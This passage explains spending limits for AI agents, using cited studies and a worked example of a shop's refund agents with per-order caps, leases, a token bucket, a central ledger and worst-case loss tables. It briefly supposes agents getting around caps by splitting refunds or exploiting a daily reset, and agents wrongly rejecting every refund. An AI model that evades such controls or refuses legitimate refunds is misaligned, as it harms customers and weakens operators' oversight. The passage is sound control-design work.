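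Limits based on normal use also interrupt normal work. Du and colleagues set each threshold at the 95th percentile of past runs, so about one ordinary run in 20 would exceed it. In Muruaga's tests, strict enforcement reduced the share of tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 if a simulated person could approve blocked actions.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can waste the money already spent. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) therefore adds a separate rule to its budget that requires the agent to leave a recoverable result before the money runs out.

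Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do harm. Suppose an agent pays a refund and reaches its limit before recording the refund. Another agent may see no record and pay the customer again. The operator can avoid this by reserving enough of the agent's budget for both steps before the first one starts.

### Limits for an agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop receives about 100 refund requests a day, averaging $40 each. The shop wants agents to handle most of them, but it wants to lose at most $5,000 in any 24 hours if the agents malfunction.

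| Choice | Setting | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | Dollars refunded, including coupons and store credit | A wrongly refunded dollar costs about a dollar |
| Maximum per order | $100, and never more than the customer paid | A person handles larger refunds |
| Parallel agents | 5, each with one unresolved refund at most | This bounds the work in progress |
| Lease | $100 per agent | It is the smallest that covers the largest refund |
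| Safety margin | $100, so the ledger stops at $4,900 | Refunds in foreign currencies may cost up to 2% more |
| Hourly limit | A token bucket that holds $500 and refills at $500 an hour | It gives people time to notice a fault |
| Lost contact | Use the remaining lease, then refuse | Agents cannot spend money the ledger has not set aside |

The maximum applies to each order instead of each payment, so an agent can't get around it by splitting a refund. Chen's system likewise treats one refund split into five as a single exposure. The shop assigns each order to one agent, which prevents two agents from both refunding it while they are out of contact.

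A central ledger deducts each lease in one step and tops it up only after the agent's last refund is resolved. Each refund counts against the limit for 24 hours after completion, so an agent can't exploit a midnight reset. If a refund's outcome is unknown, the amount continues to count against the limit until the payment service confirms the outcome.

The agents can give customers money only through the payment gateway. The gateway alone holds the credentials for issuing refunds, and it sends money only to the card that paid for the order. The agents have no shell.

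The worst case depends on how soon someone notices a fault:

| Situation | Calculation | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the shop orders a stop | 5 × $100, plus 2% | $510 |
| Fault stopped within an hour | $500 in leases + $500 in the bucket + $500 refill, plus 2% | $1,530 |
| Fault stopped within 24 hours | $4,900, plus 2% | $4,998 |
| Fault runs from Friday evening to Monday morning | 3 × $4,900, plus 2% | $14,994 |

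Without the hourly limit, five agents that each issued a $100 refund every 10 seconds would exhaust the daily limit in under two minutes. The weekend figure is three times the daily one because 64 hours can include three full daily limits. If someone checked the refunds every day and caught the fault, the loss would not exceed $4,998.

The limits would also delay some legitimate refunds. If a busy day brought 180 requests worth $7,200, about 58 of them would have to wait for a person.

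None of these settings limits the harm from wrongly refusing refunds, because an agent that rejects every request spends nothing and never reaches a limit. By Ray's criteria, no counter could guarantee that every valid request is eventually paid, because the payment could always come later and someone has to judge which requests are valid. The shop could instead send a person every request that an agent rejects or leaves unsettled for two days.
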